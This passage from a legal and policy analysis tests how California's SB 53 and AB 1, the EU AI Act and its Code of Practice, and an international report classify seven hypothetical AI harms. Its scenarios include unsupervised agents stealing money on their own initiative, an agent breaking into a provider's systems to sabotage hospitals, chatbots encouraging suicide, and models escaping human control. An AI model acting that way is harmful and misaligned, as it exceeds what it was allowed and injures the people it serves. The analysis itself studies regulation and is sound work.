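In Europe, the Code of Practice lists both cyber offence and loss of control among the risks a company must always assess. It is less clear whether the Act applies, because it generally exempts models being tested before release. That exemption may cover the unreleased model, but it is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI already had it on the European market. A provider could also argue that access to five datasets is not a "significant impact" on that market.

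### Expert help with a pathogen

A pathogen that kills 200 people falls under SB 53 because the model gave "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon and more than 50 people died. It also falls under European law, through the Code's list. This is the only one of the seven cases that clearly meets both the European and Californian definitions, and even here that depends on what the people with the pathogen intended.

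Suppose the model helped a vaccine laboratory and the pathogen leaked. The Code covers accidents with biological materials as well as attacks, so the case still falls within the European category. It probably falls outside California's, because a vaccine researcher's sample is not a weapon. A lawyer for the victims could argue that anything capable of mass killing is a weapon, whatever its maker wanted, but that definition would also cover many ordinary samples in disease laboratories. The case would no longer fit the international report's category either, because nobody acted maliciously and the model worked correctly.

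The single-incident requirement can also affect whether an attack counts. If one release starts an outbreak that kills 200 people over four months, the deaths would naturally count as one incident. If an attacker instead releases a non-contagious agent in five cities, a month apart, and kills 40 people each time, the developer can argue that there were five incidents, none of them above the threshold. Under AB 1, that argument would no longer help the developer.

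Neither version is systemic in the financial sense. Two hundred deaths are terrible, but banks would keep lending and payments would go through.

### Four hundred thefts

The thefts average $7.5 million each. Unsupervised agents committed them, SB 53 lists theft, and the law covers intangible property, which should include money in a bank account. Whether the case meets the law's definition therefore depends on whether the thefts count as a "single incident".

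The developer can point out that legislators deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from an earlier draft. A court may conclude that they did not want separate thefts added together. The state can point to a general instruction at the end of the act for courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". It can also point to ordinary usage, since nearly everybody describes the approximately 17,600 separate agent actions that Hugging Face recovered over five days in July as one incident.

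The deletion is probably the stronger argument, because legislatures routinely add general instructions of that kind, but the facts could outweigh it. The thefts look like a single operation if one company released the agents with one goal and they shared what they learned, but not if 400 customers each had an agent that went wrong on a different day. The state also doesn't need to connect all 400 thefts, since 134 of average size already exceed $1 billion.

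AB 1's lower casualty figure makes no difference here, because nobody was hurt. Oddly, if one victim were seriously injured during one theft, that theft would qualify by itself, while the other 399 might not, however much money they involved.

European law has no single-incident rule, and its test of whether the effects can spread at scale fits repeated thefts well. If the agents stole by breaking into computer systems, the Code's cyber-offence risk applies. If they only tricked people into paying, the company would have to decide for itself whether the risk was systemic. It could argue that $3 billion is small relative to the European economy, and a regulator could respond that businesses would stop trusting any payment an agent could access.

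Under the international report's categories, the thefts are malicious use if a criminal gave the agents their goal, and a malfunction if the agents stole on their own initiative. A financial supervisor would call the thefts systemic only if they interrupted lending or payments enough to hurt the wider economy, for instance by causing banks to fail.

### The update that stops the hospitals

In this case, hundreds of hospitals rely on a general-purpose model for admissions, drug orders and test results, and a faulty update disables it. More than 50 patients might die before staff restored the old version. The closest real event is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty update to security software disabled millions of computers.

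This case would still not count as catastrophic under SB 53's list of causes, and neither does a model that miscalculates drug doses. The clause on "evading" control also fits poorly, since the model did nothing to escape. AB 1's lower casualty figure would not change the classification.

If an unsupervised agent breaks into the provider's systems and plants the same fault, the risk counts as catastrophic because the harm now involves a cyberattack, even though the same hospitals stop working and the same patients die.

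Under the EU's AI Act, the dispute is over whether the risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The provider can argue that it is not, since an old and simple model can also fail everywhere at once. The Commission can answer that hospitals rely on this model because of what it can do, and that the Act's recitals mention major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors. The provider's argument fits the wording better, though the Commission's is closer to the Act's purpose. The case otherwise fits the clause on value chains, since the failure spreads from one provider to hundreds of hospitals.

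Either way, the Code would require a report on the deaths. Its shorter deadline for "irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure may not apply if care resumes the next morning.

The outage is a common-cause failure, but it is not *financial* systemic risk if it affects only hospitals. If the same update also stopped banks from making payments, that part of the event could qualify.

### A thousand deaths, one at a time

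Parents in the United States have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, alleging that conversations with a chatbot contributed to their children's suicides. In such a case, a court looks at one user's history and at what the company could have foreseen. However many of these suits succeeded, the separate deaths would not together count as a single incident under SB 53.

AB 1 would remove that obstacle, because each death would be enough harm by itself. The case would then depend on the list of causes. A person who talked somebody into suicide would usually face a lesser charge than murder, and SB 53 does not list manslaughter or assisting suicide. A prosecutor might call it murder if the chatbot had coerced or deceived the user. That reading could cover a few extreme conversations, but hardly a thousand deaths in which the chatbot was one influence among several.

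The European definition is more likely to apply, because a risk can be systemic due to a model's reach and because public health is one of the interests the definition protects. The Code also mentions public mental health. But users could form the same attachments to a much weaker companion chatbot and get the same bad answers from it, so the provider can again say that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. The Commission would have a stronger argument if it had evidence that the newest models are more persuasive, or remember more about their users, and that this makes them more dangerous to people in distress.

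A model that encourages self-harm against its developer's wishes fits the international report's category of malfunctions. If the model's answers are acceptable but users become so dependent on it that they withdraw from everyone else, the harm is closer to the report's systemic risk to human autonomy.

### The handover that nobody can reverse

If institutions hand decisions to AI models until people can no longer take them back, the case meets no element of the Californian definition. It need not involve deaths or lost property, and it has no single incident. The clause on "evading" control comes closest, but it does not apply because people gave the models control.

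AB 1 may cover a small part of this case. If the institutions include AI laboratories that let existing models design new ones, this could be recursive self-improvement, which the bill would treat as a catastrophic risk. The bill would not cover a ministry that left its budget to a model, or a court that left its sentencing to one.

European law protects "society as a whole" and could in principle cover the handover. The Code's description of loss of control does not clearly fit, because it concerns people who can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the handover, an official may still be able to switch off each model but have no staff who could do the job afterwards. A regulator can argue that an off switch nobody dares use gives no real control. A provider can argue that governments chose to dismiss their staff and that no test of its model could have predicted this.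 Both arguments are sound, so the Act's duties on providers are unlikely to be enough.

The international report covers this case most clearly, since human autonomy is one of the two subjects it treats as systemic. A financial supervisor might notice nothing, because the banks could be running better than before.

### A trillion dollars on paper

In the trading case, many firms' AI systems react to the same signal and sell at once. SB 53 excludes any "loss of value of equity" from the damage it counts, so a fall in share prices would not count toward the law's dollar threshold, however large it was.

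The exclusion covers only equity. If the selling also drove down government bonds, a lawyer could argue that bonds are intangible property and that a fall in their value is damage. But the owner would still have the bond. The state would also need a listed cause, and selling too fast is not a cyberattack or theft. AB 1 would leave both problems in place.

Whether the crash is systemic in the financial sense depends on what happens after prices fall. On a stock market worth $60 trillion, a $1 trillion loss is a fall of 1.7 percent, which is an ordinary bad day. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within the hour. But if the firms had bought their shares with borrowed money, the fall might ruin them and then their lenders, and businesses might be unable to borrow. The crash would clearly meet the 2009 definition only if it had these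 effects. Otherwise it is closer to an ordinary market downturn, which Schwarcz calls *systematic* risk.

The European market clause, usually hard to satisfy, is easy to satisfy here if enough of the losses fall in Europe. The capability clause is harder, because simple trading programs can also sell in a herd. The Commission's case is strongest if the firms' systems all run on one advanced model and reach the same trade by the same reasoning. If ten different models reached the same conclusion, it would be hard to say which provider should have assessed the risk.

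This case doesn't clearly fit any of the international report's categories. No one meant harm, each system may have worked as intended, and the 2026 edition covers only work and human autonomy under systemic risks.

### Which clauses cause the disagreements

Deleting clauses from the definitions shows which ones exclude each case. Without the single-incident requirement, SB 53 would cover the 400 thefts but still not the chatbot deaths, which lack a listed cause. Without the list of causes, it would cover the hospital update if more than 50 patients died, but still not the chatbot deaths, because each is a separate incident. It would cover those deaths only if both clauses were deleted, whereas AB 1 would cover them if just its list were deleted. No version would cover the handover or the market crash, which involve no deaths and no property that the law counts.

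In Europe, the advanced-capability clause is a main source of doubt about the same four cases that the list of causes keeps out of SB 53: the hospital update, the chatbot deaths, the handover and the market crash. In all four, the harm comes mostly from how many people or institutions rely on a model, and less from anything that only the best models can do. A European regulator can still argue that these cases qualify, whereas California's list leaves little room for that argument.

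The casualty figure has had most of the attention in Sacramento, but lowering it to one would not bring any more of the seven cases under the definition. The break-in at Hugging Face is the only case where the figure is part of the sole unmet requirement, and that requirement would still be unmet.
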